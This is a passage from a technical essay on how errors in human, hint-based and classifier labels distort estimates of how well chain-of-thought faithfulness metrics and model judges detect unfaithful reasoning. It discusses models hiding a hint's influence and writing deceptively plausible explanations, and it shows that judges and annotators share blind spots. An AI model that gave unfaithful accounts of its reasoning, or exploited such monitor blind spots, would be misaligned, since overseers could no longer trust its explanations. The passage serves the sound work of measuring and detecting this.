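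The bounds are tight for one set of faithfulness data. On the hints that appealed to someone's opinion, Young's pipeline flagged only 56 of 2,034 chains, so it can't have caught more than 56 unfaithful ones, however its errors relate to Sonnet's. If Sonnet's labels had the error rates of the running example, about 1,044 chains would be unfaithful, and the pipeline's sensitivity would be between 0.4% and 5.4%. Its sensitivity could reach 50% only if at most 112 chains were unfaithful, in which case Sonnet wrongly flagged at least 43% of the faithful ones. We found almost the same threshold earlier by assuming independence, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

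Researchers can report the widest range first and then show how each added assumption narrows it, as in the table above. Obradović calls the widest range a "domain of consensus" because people who disagree about how the errors are related can all accept it. A reader who thinks the errors are independent can use 0.80, and one who suspects shared mistakes can use the lower part of the range.

### Single estimates with partly known error rates

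Some researchers want a single estimate but don't want to pretend that they know the error rates exactly. One option is to treat the rates as random. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes in brain scans, used radiologists' consensus readings as its reference. The study first applied a correction at nine fixed combinations of error rates. It then drew the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity 50,000 times from distributions with averages of 0.92 and 0.98, and corrected the results each time. (The lowest sensitivity among the fixed combinations was 0.95, so they didn't cover the average of the random draws.)

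The study discarded draws that led to negative counts and reported the share that remained. Discarding draws this way can hide shared errors. In the BinaxNOW data, it would remove every draw in which PCR's sensitivity was below 99/104 (95.2%). The remaining draws would make PCR look better than the evidence suggested and would conceal the sign that both tests were missing the same people.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model fails at a task, using an approach between fixed error rates and bounds. Like Lee and colleagues, they combine a small set of human-labeled responses with a much larger set labeled only by a model judge, and they treat the human labels as the truth.

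Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the observed labels most probable. The share of the large set that the judge flags ties the failure rate to the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The small set provides direct evidence about all three quantities, but when it is very small, the estimates of the judge's accuracy can be implausible. The method therefore keeps the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labeled responses. For example, if the judge caught 17 of 20 failures, its sensitivity would have to stay between about 0.72 and 0.91. The intervals narrow as the number of human labels grows.

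Shen, Balashankar and colleagues tested this on two real datasets, estimating how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments and how often the Alpaca-7B model produced unsafe text. On both, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unconstrained methods. A second version grouped the responses by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 23% lower on the toxic comments and more than 30% lower on the unsafe text. The largest improvements came when there were few human labels.

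The gain comes from accepting a little bias in exchange for less random variation. To analyze this trade-off, the paper considers a simpler case in which the judge's error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the resulting bias, but it does shrink the advantage in random variation, so the unconstrained method eventually does better. When failures are rare, errors in the judge's assumed false positive rate matter most. At a failure rate of 5%, such an error shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the judge's assumed sensitivity. The analysis doesn't cover the intervals used in the experiments, or account for the use of the same human labels to both set the limits and compute the estimate.

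A faithfulness researcher could use this method to estimate how often a model's explanations are unfaithful, with the metric as the judge. The method would also estimate the metric's sensitivity and specificity, but only relative to human labels that are assumed to be correct. If those labels also contain errors, the researcher could try to bound their error rates instead. But without further assumptions, every point in the identified set would fit the two-by-two table equally well, so the researcher could not use maximum likelihood to choose among them.

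## Whether the metric and the labels make the same mistakes

The corrections assume that a metric and its labels share mistakes only by chance, while the bounds allow for any number of shared mistakes. Even a modest number beyond chance can make a correction misleading. In the running example, if the metric and the labels shared 24 more mistakes among the 1,000 explanations than expected by chance, the metric's true sensitivity would be 0.70, not the 0.80 that the correction gives.

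### The size of the error

Count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, and let c1 be the covariance between the metric's verdicts and the labels among truly unfaithful explanations. Both then flag a share SeM × SeL + c1 of these explanations, where under conditional independence they would both flag SeM × SeL. Let c0 be the same covariance among truly faithful explanations, so that both wrongly flag a share (1 − SpM)(1 − SpL) + c0 of those. The average over the whole test set is

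k = p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0

The metric and the labels each flag as many explanations as before, so the dependence only moves explanations between cells. It adds N × k to each of cells a and d and subtracts it from each of b and c. N × k is also the number of mistakes the metric and the labels share beyond what chance would produce.

The corrected sensitivity is (g × SpL − b) / (N(SpL − 1) + e). Only b has changed, so the numerator is too high by N × k. The denominator equals N × p × JL, where JL is the labels' Youden's index. This gives

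corrected sensitivity = SeM + k / (p × JL)

and, by the same steps,

corrected specificity = SpM + k / ((1 − p) × JL)

With k = 0.024 in the running example, the corrected sensitivity is too high by 0.024/0.24, or 0.10, and the corrected specificity by 0.024/0.56, or 0.043. The correction reports 0.80 for both, but the true values are 0.70 and 0.757. Here is one way this could happen:

| Truth | Label | Explanations | Metric flags | Metric passes |
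|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | 255 | 192 | 63 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 35 | 19 | 16 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Faithful | Faithful | 665 | 151 | 514 |

The metric and the labels miss the same 27 unfaithful explanations and flag the same 19 faithful ones, so they share 46 mistakes. If their errors were independent and occurred at the same rates, they would share 22.

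The error in the corrected sensitivity also equals (c1 + c0 × (1 − p)/p) / JL. When unfaithful explanations are rare, (1 − p)/p is large, so shared false alarms cause most of the error. At a prevalence of 5%, a c0 of only 0.01 would make the corrected sensitivity 0.24 too high.

In a supplement to their simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tried eight combinations of covariances for a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and a reference standard with both at 0.90. At those accuracies, each covariance can range from −0.02 to 0.08. Every correction they tried gave wrong answers, including a second formula by Brenner, meant for positively correlated tests. By our formula, if both covariances were 0.08 and the prevalence were 50%, the Staquet estimators would give this test a sensitivity of 1.00 instead of 0.80.

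### Why the two-by-two table can't settle the matter

Adding up the rows that share a label in the table above gives a = 211, b = 169, c = 79 and d = 541, the same counts that independent errors produced. A researcher who sees only these counts can't tell a metric with a sensitivity of 0.80 and no extra shared mistakes from one with a sensitivity of 0.70 and 24 extra shared mistakes.

Four counts with a fixed total provide three independent pieces of information, but even when the labels' error rates are known, four unknowns remain: the prevalence, the metric's sensitivity, its specificity, and k. Any k from −0.013 to 0.051 fits the running example, and these values give sensitivities from 0.853 down to 0.587, the same range we found with the bounds.

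Adding another test also adds covariances to estimate, so it doesn't solve the problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* works through a case in which patients took the same colorectal cancer test twice and a reference test once. Three results have eight possible combinations, which are too few to estimate every accuracy and every covariance. The analysis therefore had to assume that the reference test's errors were independent of the other test's.

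### Uncorrected figures and rankings

Shared mistakes raise the apparent sensitivity by k/q, where q is the share of explanations that the labels flag. Label errors lower it, and either effect can be larger. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) studied a test and a reference that both had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, with moderately dependent errors. The apparent sensitivity was too low when the disease was rare and too high when it was common, and the opposite was true of specificity. If both covariances are 0.06, our formulas show that these biases change direction at a prevalence of 50%.

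A correction can therefore make the estimate less accurate. In the dependent version of the running example, the true sensitivity is 0.70 and the apparent sensitivity is 0.728. The correction raises the estimate to 0.80 because it removes only one of two biases that had nearly canceled.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test's apparent and corrected sensitivities are both too high. The reference test detects half of all infections and never gives a false positive. The new test's true sensitivity is 80%, but it appears to be 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people. The Staquet estimators would leave the 96% unchanged, because they adjust sensitivity only for false positives in the reference.

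Label errors can then also change how metrics rank by J, because each metric has its own k. The two metrics just compared have true J values of 0.60 and 0.46, but both have a measured J of 0.49. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen and colleagues found that model judges agreed with the human labels better than any other kind of metric, but some of that lead could come from the judges repeating the annotators' mistakes.

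### Where shared mistakes come from

Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume independence when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. A model judge and a human annotator don't clearly meet this condition, because both decide by reading the explanation.

Dentistry has the same problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of software that detects infections at the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the labels came from people reading the same images the software analyzed. If an infection doesn't show up on an X-ray, the software and the dentist will both miss it. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the labels came from two people reading the same X-rays, while a product from the same family had 47.9% when the labels came from three-dimensional scans. The two studies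 also differed in size and patients, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

Hiding the software's output from the dentists doesn't prevent these shared mistakes. Alkhattab and Bokhary argue that only labels based on information the software did not use can prevent them. For a model judge, such labels could come from planted hints or edited models.

The annotators of *FaithCoT-Bench* looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. Angdembay and colleagues' prompt for their GPT-4o-mini judge describes similar signs, including steps that don't support the answer. Llama's derivation of the suggested answer in the earlier algebra example has none of these signs, so an annotator and a judge who saw only the text would probably both wrongly judge it faithful. If stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations, as Shen and colleagues think, this shared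 mistake may become more common.

The metric and the labels can also share false alarms. Obradović gives the example of patients with a viral sore throat who also carry streptococcus bacteria. They can test positive on both a rapid test and a culture, although the bacteria are not making them ill. Similarly, an explanation may faithfully describe the reasoning that led a model to a wrong answer, and both the annotator and the judge may take the error as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful.

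Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, list other features that can influence both human and AI annotators, including response length and the order in which responses appear. They prove that if judgments share a lasting bias, a procedure that treats each new judgment as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Adding more judges of the same kind would not fix the labels in that case.

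Researchers have measured shared mistakes between model judges on other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their errors on pairs with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, although each was right more than 90% of the time.

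The 24 extra shared mistakes in our example are realistic by this standard, since they correspond to a correlation of 0.28 among unfaithful explanations and 0.16 among faithful ones. Hossain and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. A researcher who has to test one model judge against another's labels might therefore do better with two quite different models, provided the weaker one is still accurate enough to be useful.

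Shared mistakes can also be more common in one class than in the other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were false reports of a contradiction. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for this with a separate pattern of dependence for each true class, similar to c1 and c0 here.

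### Detection results on FaithCoT-Bench

Angdembay and colleagues compared several metrics with the human labels of *FaithCoT-Bench* and then repeated the comparison separately for right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs, with each metric read as its designers intended:

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | n/a | n/a |
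| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step-deletion score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prefix instability | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |

Prefix instability measures how much the answer's probabilities shift as the model reads each step, and more movement is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. The judge's figures cover all 1,303 labeled chains. The other figures cover the 633 Llama and Qwen chains with every score available, on which the judge's overall AUROC was 0.771.

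The first row shows how closely the labels follow correctness. It is not a usable metric, because it requires the answer key. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. By the annotators' codes, 69% of the unfaithful chains have wrong answers and 71% of the faithful ones have right answers, so the AUROC is 0.70. Only the judge clearly did better, with a lead of 0.079 on the full set of chains (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.117).

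Unfaithful reasoning may really be more common when the answer is wrong. But Angdembay and colleagues accept that the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong and that this may have influenced their labels. The judge did not see the answer key, yet its scores predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. If the annotators and the judge both sometimes mistook an error for unfaithfulness, they shared false alarms, and the judge's 0.782 is higher than independent errors would have made it.

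The judge beat chance both among right answers and among wrong answers, so it was doing more than recognizing wrong answers. The four families of algorithmic metrics did not detectably beat chance on wrong answers, but their confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a modest effect, up to about 0.60 for the step-deletion score read in reverse.

We concluded earlier that the judge probably works better on right answers, but we assumed that its errors were independent of the annotators' errors. Shared mistakes weaken that conclusion. If both the annotators and the judge tend to label a polished explanation of a right answer as faithful when it isn't, the 0.830 is inflated, and the judge may not be much better on right answers than on wrong ones.

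One experiment suggests that the annotators' labels reflect more than the surface of the text. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on Llama's internal activity, using only labels from the hint procedure, so the probes could not have picked up the annotators' habits. On wrong answers that the annotators had labeled, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.616 across the model's layers, which was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). A classifier trained on the text of the same hint examples scored 0.476. The result did not hold for Qwen, where the probes averaged 0.484.

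### Why the step-deletion score falls below chance

The step-deletion score's AUROC of 0.349 means unfaithful chains usually get higher scores than faithful ones, the opposite of what the designers intended. Independent label errors only pull an AUROC toward 0.5, so they can't explain a value below 0.5 if the annotators beat chance.

A calculation error is unlikely because Angdembay and colleagues got 0.348 directly from the scores that the benchmark's creators published. Reversed labels are also unlikely, since the judge does well against the same labels.

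The annotators could instead make their mistakes on chains that the score ranks correctly. In the most extreme case, the score would rank every unfaithful chain they missed as more suspicious than all the correctly labeled chains, and every faithful chain they wrongly flagged as less suspicious than all of them. With the error rates of our running example, the true AUROC would then be about 0.53, so even these mistakes would hide a metric barely better than chance. With a label sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.90, the true AUROC could reach 0.70, so such mistakes are a more serious explanation if the annotators were less accurate.

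If annotators were biased against wrong answers, that would create some of this pattern. Faithful chains had an average score of 0.371 when the answer was wrong and 0.230 when it was right, so annotators who wrongly flagged chains because of their wrong answers would tend to flag those with higher scores. But this bias can't explain the result among chains with right answers, where the AUROC is even lower, at 0.333. Differences in length don't explain it either, because the result barely changed when Angdembay and colleagues adjusted for the number of steps.

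Their explanation is that the score measures how much the answer depends on the written steps, which is not the same as faithfulness. A model that has solved a problem can often recover from losing a step. A model that was justifying an answer it couldn't have reached alone has only the written steps to rely on, so deleting one does more damage. The averages fit this explanation, with right answers scoring 0.230 when the reasoning was faithful and 0.405 when it was unfaithful.

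The score was also below chance on the hint-based labels, which involved no annotators. Replacing the user's suggestion with a note about the answer key hardly changed the AUROCs, which went from 0.389 to 0.390 for Llama and from 0.251 to 0.270 for Qwen. All the answers in these sets were right, so a bias against wrong answers can't have lowered the AUROCs.

But this evidence is not fully independent, because the faithful examples all came from problems that the model had solved unaided. The score could be low on them because those problems were easier for the model.

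The hint-based labels also contain errors. When the researchers gave Llama the problems from its unfaithful set again without a hint, it solved 59% of them on a single new attempt. It failed both of two new attempts on only 47 of the 185 problems. Some of the switches to the hinted answer may therefore have been luck.

The most likely explanation is that the score mainly reflects how easily the model can recover the answer, with label errors playing a smaller part. Angdembay and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva that used constructed labels and found below-chance AUROCs for related metrics. A stronger test would compare faithful and unfaithful explanations of problems that are equally hard for the model.

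Reversing the score doesn't make it a good metric. Its AUROC becomes 0.651 overall, no better than using only whether the answer is wrong. On wrong answers alone, its AUROC is 0.530, which is indistinguishable from chance.

### Correcting within groups

If the metric and the labels share mistakes because both are affected by whether the answer is right, researchers can stratify the data by applying the correction to right and wrong answers separately and then combining the results. This works when the metric's errors are independent of the labels' errors within each group, even if they are related in the full set.

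Suppose we have 400 wrong answers and 600 right ones. Both the labels and the metric flag more explanations when the answer is wrong, but their errors are otherwise unrelated.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unfaithful | 200 of 400 | 100 of 600 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Label sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Label specificity | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Metric's true sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
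| Metric's true specificity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Corrected sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Corrected specificity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Applying the correction to all 1,000 explanations at once gives a sensitivity of 0.86, when the true value is 0.80. Applying it to each group separately gives the right values in both. To combine the two sensitivities, we weight each by the estimated number of unfaithful explanations in its group, which gives (0.90 × 200 + 0.60 × 100)/300, or 0.80. For specificity, we weight by the estimated number of faithful explanations instead.

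We must estimate the labels' error rates separately in each group. If we use the overall rates of 0.83 and 0.93 in both groups, the corrected sensitivity is 0.85 for wrong answers and 0.95 for right ones. We would conclude that the metric worked better on right answers, when it works much worse on them. Combining these two figures gives 0.86 again, so splitting the data would have achieved nothing.

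Smaller groups make the estimates less certain as well. If the assumed label specificity is too low by 0.01, the corrected sensitivity rises by about 0.006 for wrong answers but by 0.040 for right ones, where unfaithful explanations are rarer. Researchers could also group explanations by length, subject or the model that wrote them, but each division leaves fewer explanations per group and requires another set of label error rates.

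Stratification removes only the dependence that comes from the grouping variable. If fluent writing misleads both the annotators and the judge, it can do so among both right and wrong answers, and the formula for k then applies within each group. In this example, six extra shared mistakes among the 600 right answers would make the corrected sensitivity for that group 0.09 too high.

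## How well the error rates of faithfulness labels are known

To correct a metric's accuracy within groups, researchers need the labels' sensitivity and specificity in each group. The studies that produced the labels discussed so far measured neither rate, even for a whole test set. They measured related quantities, such as how often annotators agreed or how often a model solved a problem again without a hint. These quantities sometimes rule out some of the possible values for sensitivity or specificity.

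### Human labels

Two experts labeled *FaithCoT-Bench*. Shen and colleagues report that the experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across subject areas, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the labels are reliable.

But these figures describe agreement at the end of the process, after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Two people who do this will agree closely whether they are right or wrong. Agreement in the first round, when they labeled the chains separately, would tell us more. If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, then on a scale from 0 to 1

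kappa = p(1 − p) × J² / [q(1 − q)]

where p is the prevalence, J is each annotator's Youden's index and q is the share of chains that each one flags. Two annotators with the label error rates of our running example would have a first-round kappa of 0.65. At the same prevalence of 30%, a first-round kappa of 0.81 would mean that each annotator was right about 96% of the time, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity.

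That calculation still depends on the two annotators' errors being independent, but both read the same text and looked for the same signs. They saw the question, the chain and the answer, but not what happened inside the model. Shen and colleagues leave for future work whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process.

One of their published examples may be a false alarm. The model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from a Greek term for deep sleep, concluded that it had never stood for a phrase, and chose the correct answer. The annotators marked the chain unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Those steps don't appear to contain a reversal, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation. If the label is wrong, it still counts as agreement when kappa is calculated, because the annotators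 agreed on it.

The released data contain more direct evidence of errors. Most chains have both a yes-or-no label and a four-way code that combines faithfulness with the correctness of the answer. Angdembay and colleagues found that the two conflict on 56 of 1,303 chains. One of the two must be wrong in each conflict, so their error rates add up to at least 4.3%, and at least one of those rates is 2.1% or more. The true rates could be much higher, because a chain that the annotators misjudged in both places produces no conflict.

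Of the 56 conflicts, 49 are chains that the yes-or-no label marks as unfaithful and the code marks as faithful. The yes-or-no labels would have a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 if the codes were always right, and the codes would have a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.99 if the yes-or-no labels were. Error rates like those of our running example are therefore plausible for these labels. The conflicts affect 7.0% of the chains with wrong answers and 2.5% of those with right answers, so a single pair of rates probably doesn't fit both groups.

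The labels also changed between versions. The published paper reports 389 unfaithful chains, 52% of them with wrong answers. The release that Angdembay and colleagues analyzed has 340, 69% of them with wrong answers. The number of chains with right answers hardly changed, from 790 to 789, but the number of those marked unfaithful fell from 185 to 107. If these are nearly the same chains, the annotators must have changed at least 77 of the labels on them, or about 10%, and one version is wrong about each. The older labels are no longer public, so researchers can't check this or tell which version is better.

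Mistakes can also enter after annotation. Until July 2026, the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The annotators' instruction sheet uses 0 for unfaithful, while the yes-or-no labels in the release use 1, so a researcher who confused the two systems would reverse every label. Angdembay and colleagues found the documentation error by comparing the codes with the stored answers, which any user of the data can do.

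### Labels from planted hints

A hint label depends on whether the model switched to the hinted answer and whether its explanation mentioned the hint. The model may have switched by chance, since Llama solved 59% of the problems in its unfaithful set when it tried them again without the hint.

The 59% figure shows that many of the switches could have happened by chance, but it does not tell us how many of the unfaithful labels are wrong. Suppose a model has failed each of 100 problems once but would solve each on 59% of attempts. If the model ignores the hint completely, it will still switch to the right answer on about 59 of them, and the procedure will label those 59 faithful derivations unfaithful. If the model copies the hint every time, it will switch on all 100, and every label will be right. In both cases, asking the switched problems again without the hint would produce a success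 rate of about 59%, so the figure is compatible with all of the unfaithful labels being wrong and with none of them being wrong.

Comparing success rates with and without the hint would separate these cases. If a model gets 80% of its previously failed problems right with the hint, and 40% right on a second attempt without it, then at least half of the switches depended on the hint. This comparison requires a second attempt at all the failed problems. The 59% figure covers only the problems on which Llama switched, which are probably easier than the rest.

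Angdembay and colleagues describe their label as a record of what happened in one pair of runs, not as a claim that the model was unable to solve the problem. They also made a stricter set from problems that the model failed on two further attempts, which left 47 of 185 for Llama and 20 of 70 for Qwen. This should remove many lucky switches, but it also selects the hardest problems. Llama failed 25% of its problems twice, but would have failed only 17% twice if each had the same 59% chance of success, so the problems clearly differ in difficulty. A metric might separate the strict set from the faithful examples just by detecting hard problems.

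The search for mentions of the hint can also miss some. Angdembay and colleagues used text patterns to remove chains that referred to the hint. In a second version of the experiment, where the hint was a note about the answer key, a further check found that 4 of 187 Llama chains mentioned "the given answer" but had passed the filter. This error rate is small, but any mentions worded in a way that neither check covered would remain in the data.

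The faithful labels have received less attention. They rest on the assumption that a model which solves a problem unaided also explains it faithfully, but annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* marked 26 of the same Llama model's 163 explanations for right answers (16%) as unfaithful. If the same share applied to Llama's 428 faithful examples in the hint data, about 68 of those labels would be wrong. This is only a rough indication, because the questions were different and the annotators may have been mistaken.

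*Lie to Me*, which produced the chains that Young later used to compare classifiers, ran each model at temperature 0, which removes most random variation. It counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. But any added text can change an answer, regardless of its content. We can estimate how often this happens from switches to the other wrong options. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions correctly without a hint. With the hint, 250 answers move to the hinted option and 20 move to each of the other two wrong options. If the researchers chose the hinted option at random, as in *Lie to Me*, we would expect about 20 of the 250 switches even if the hint's content had no effect. This estimate may be a little low, because a persuasive hint also attracts answers that would otherwise have moved to the other options.

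### Labels from classifiers

The three classifiers that Young compared gave faithfulness rates between 69.7% and 82.6% on the same chains. Differences between verdicts on individual chains reveal more about the errors than these totals do. Here is how the pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 compare on each type of hint:

| What the hint said | Pipeline: unfaithful | Sonnet: unfaithful | Different verdicts | Kappa |
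|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert favors this answer | 3% | 46% | 44% | 0.06 |
| The model gave this answer before | 31% | 64% | 49% | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 40% | 30% | 29% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 19% | 22% | 19% | 0.42 |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 12% | 21% | 18% | 0.35 |

If each chain has one right label, the two classifiers' error rates must add up to at least the share of chains on which they disagree. On the expert hints, one or both classifiers are therefore wrong on at least 22% of the chains. On the grader hints, the minimum is about 10%. As with the human labels, disagreement doesn't reveal the chains on which both are wrong.

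The kappa of 0.06 is close to the highest value possible here, even though it looks like nearly random disagreement. Sonnet flagged 937 chains, including 54 of the 56 that the pipeline flagged. If it had flagged all 56, kappa would still have been only 0.064. The two classifiers differ mainly in how many chains they flag, and kappa doesn't show which of them has the better threshold.

Young did not check any of the classifiers against human labels, and agreement between them is a poor substitute. The text patterns and the pipeline can't validate each other, because the pipeline accepts everything that the patterns match.

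The figures for the text patterns are also inconsistent. Averaging Young's rates for the 12 models, weighted by the number of chains, gives the published 74.4%, but averaging the rates for the five hint types in the same way gives 81.9%. Both breakdowns are supposed to cover the same chains, so at least one contains an error.

A classifier's labels can depend as much on which text it is given as on how it judges that text. *Lie to Me* searched the models' reasoning and final responses separately for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Running the same classifier on only the responses would change almost all of that model's labels.

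### Labels from edited models

Zaman and Srivastava call their test causal diagnosticity. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs in which it scores the explanation that fits the edited model's planted facts strictly higher than the one that fits those planted in a different copy. A metric that assigned scores at random, without ties, would get 0.5.

The test has four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies about countries and cities, counting objects of a certain kind, and answering questions that take several steps. Zaman and Srivastava used two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. For the main experiments, they constructed the explanations instead of letting the models write them, so that each would mention the planted facts. The rewording test was the most consistent metric, scoring above 0.5 (chance) in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly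 so in only five. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions.

The highest score was 0.939, which the CC-SHAP metric achieved on Gemma's analogies. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the question that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. It scored 0.318 on the same task with Qwen.

All of these results depend on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared the perplexity of the two explanations in each pair. Perplexity is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability, so after a successful edit, the fitting explanation should usually have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. They suspect this is because the edits conflicted with well-known facts, such as the capitals of countries. The explanations that models wrote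 themselves often left out the planted facts on the analogy and counting tasks, which also suggests that some edits failed.

But perplexity also depends on wording, so it does not directly measure label errors. The two explanations in a fact-checking pair can differ by a single word, such as the name of a city. In an analogy pair, one explanation says Paris is the capital of France and the other says Paris is a city in France. The first may be more probable simply because people write it more often.

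The diagnosticity scores themselves set a limit on the label errors. Suppose that a share r of the pairs is labeled the wrong way round, independently of the metric's choices, and that there are no ties. The metric then succeeds on the correctly labeled pairs that it ranks correctly and on the reversed pairs that it ranks wrongly:

observed = true × (1 − r) + (1 − true) × r

which gives

true diagnosticity = (observed − r) / (1 − 2r)

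The result must lie between 0 and 1, so an observed value of 0.939 requires r to be at most 0.061 or at least 0.939. Sampling error in the 1,000 pairs raises the first limit to about 0.08. If around half of the analogy pairs were reversed at random, as the perplexity check might suggest, no metric could be expected to score near 0.939.

Nearly all the analogy labels may be right, and the perplexity check misleading. Or nearly all of them may be reversed, in which case CC-SHAP's true diagnosticity on Gemma is at most 0.061. The label errors might also be related to the metric's choices. Every analogy pair compares a sentence about capitals with a sentence about cities, so a metric that always rated one wording higher would score close to 0 or 1 regardless of what the edits had done. This would also help explain why CC-SHAP does so well with one model and so badly with the other. Researchers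 could test this by varying the wording of the explanations while keeping the planted facts the same.

Label errors can't explain the lowest scores in the study. The counterfactual edits test scored 0.000 in all eight combinations, and a metric based on whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer never scored above 0.077. Both metrics give yes-or-no style results, so most pairs end in ties, which count as failures and remain ties if the pair is reversed. If researchers counted each tie as half a success, a metric that tied on every pair would score 0.5, and the formula for r would apply to these metrics too.

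### Checking a random sample and repeating runs

When experts can tell whether a label is correct, as they can with mentions of a hint, the simplest way to measure label error rates is to have them check a random sample of the labels. Young considered it infeasible to label all 10,276 chains by hand but thought labeling some of them would be valuable.

A few hundred expert-checked chains can be enough to establish that the labels' specificity is high. If experts find no wrong flags among 300 truly faithful chains, we can be 95% confident that specificity is at least 0.99. We found that when 5% of chains are unfaithful, specificity has to be about 0.995 for 90% of the positive labels to be right. Confirming that would take about 600 faithful chains without an error. Sensitivity is harder to measure when few chains are unfaithful. Researchers can check more of the chains that the labels flag,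 provided they weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Researchers have to draw the experts' sample at random within each group they choose. If the experts skip the chains they find difficult, as the *FaithCoT-Bench* annotators did when they discarded unsettled cases, the labels will look more accurate than they are on ordinary data.

Repeating the labeling takes less work, but it measures only consistency. A list of text patterns gives the same verdict every time, so a repeat shows nothing about its accuracy. A model judge's verdicts may vary, and some researchers take the majority verdict of several runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows that this doesn't reliably help, because voting makes the judge more consistent even on chains where it is usually wrong. If the judge is right on 80% of its runs for a chain, the majority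 of three independent runs is right about 90% of the time. If it is right on only 40%, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

### Latent class models

A latent class model estimates error rates without labels that are assumed to be correct. It takes the verdicts of several fallible tests and finds the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

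Two tests on one set of explanations aren't enough, because the two-by-two table provides three independent pieces of information and there are five unknowns: the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Hui and Walter solved this by applying both tests to two groups with different prevalences. The two tables together provide six pieces of information for six unknowns: two prevalences and the same two sensitivities and two specificities.

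Let q1 and q2 be the shares of explanations that the tests flag in one group, and J1 and J2 their Youden's indices. For that group,

q1 = (1 − specificity of test 1) + p × J1

q2 = (1 − specificity of test 2) + p × J2

share flagged by both − q1 × q2 = p(1 − p) × J1 × J2

Writing the same equations for the other group, with its own p, brings the total to six. The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups and the two tests to make independent errors within each class. The prevalences must also differ between the groups, or the second group adds no new information. Researchers must also assume that the tests do better than chance, because swapping "faithful" and "unfaithful" throughout gives a second solution that fits equally well.

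We can try this on Young's data, with the pipeline and Sonnet as the tests and two types of hint as the groups. The equations have a sensible solution when the two types are hints about a previous answer and hints about a leaked key. In this solution, the pipeline has a sensitivity of 0.36 and a specificity of 0.97, and Sonnet has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.99. The prevalence of unfaithful chains is 85% for the previous-answer hints and 26% for the leaked-key hints.

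The five types of hint make ten pairs, and all but the first fail. For four of them the equations have no solution, because the pipeline flags more chains in one group and Sonnet flags more in the other. The remaining five give impossible values, such as a specificity of 1.08 for the pipeline from the metadata and grader hints. Some of the failures are small enough to be chance, but together they show that the assumptions don't hold across these hints. The classifiers' error rates change with the type of hint, their errors are related, or the two classifiers don't detect the same property. The first pair's result therefore can't be trusted just because it looks sensible.

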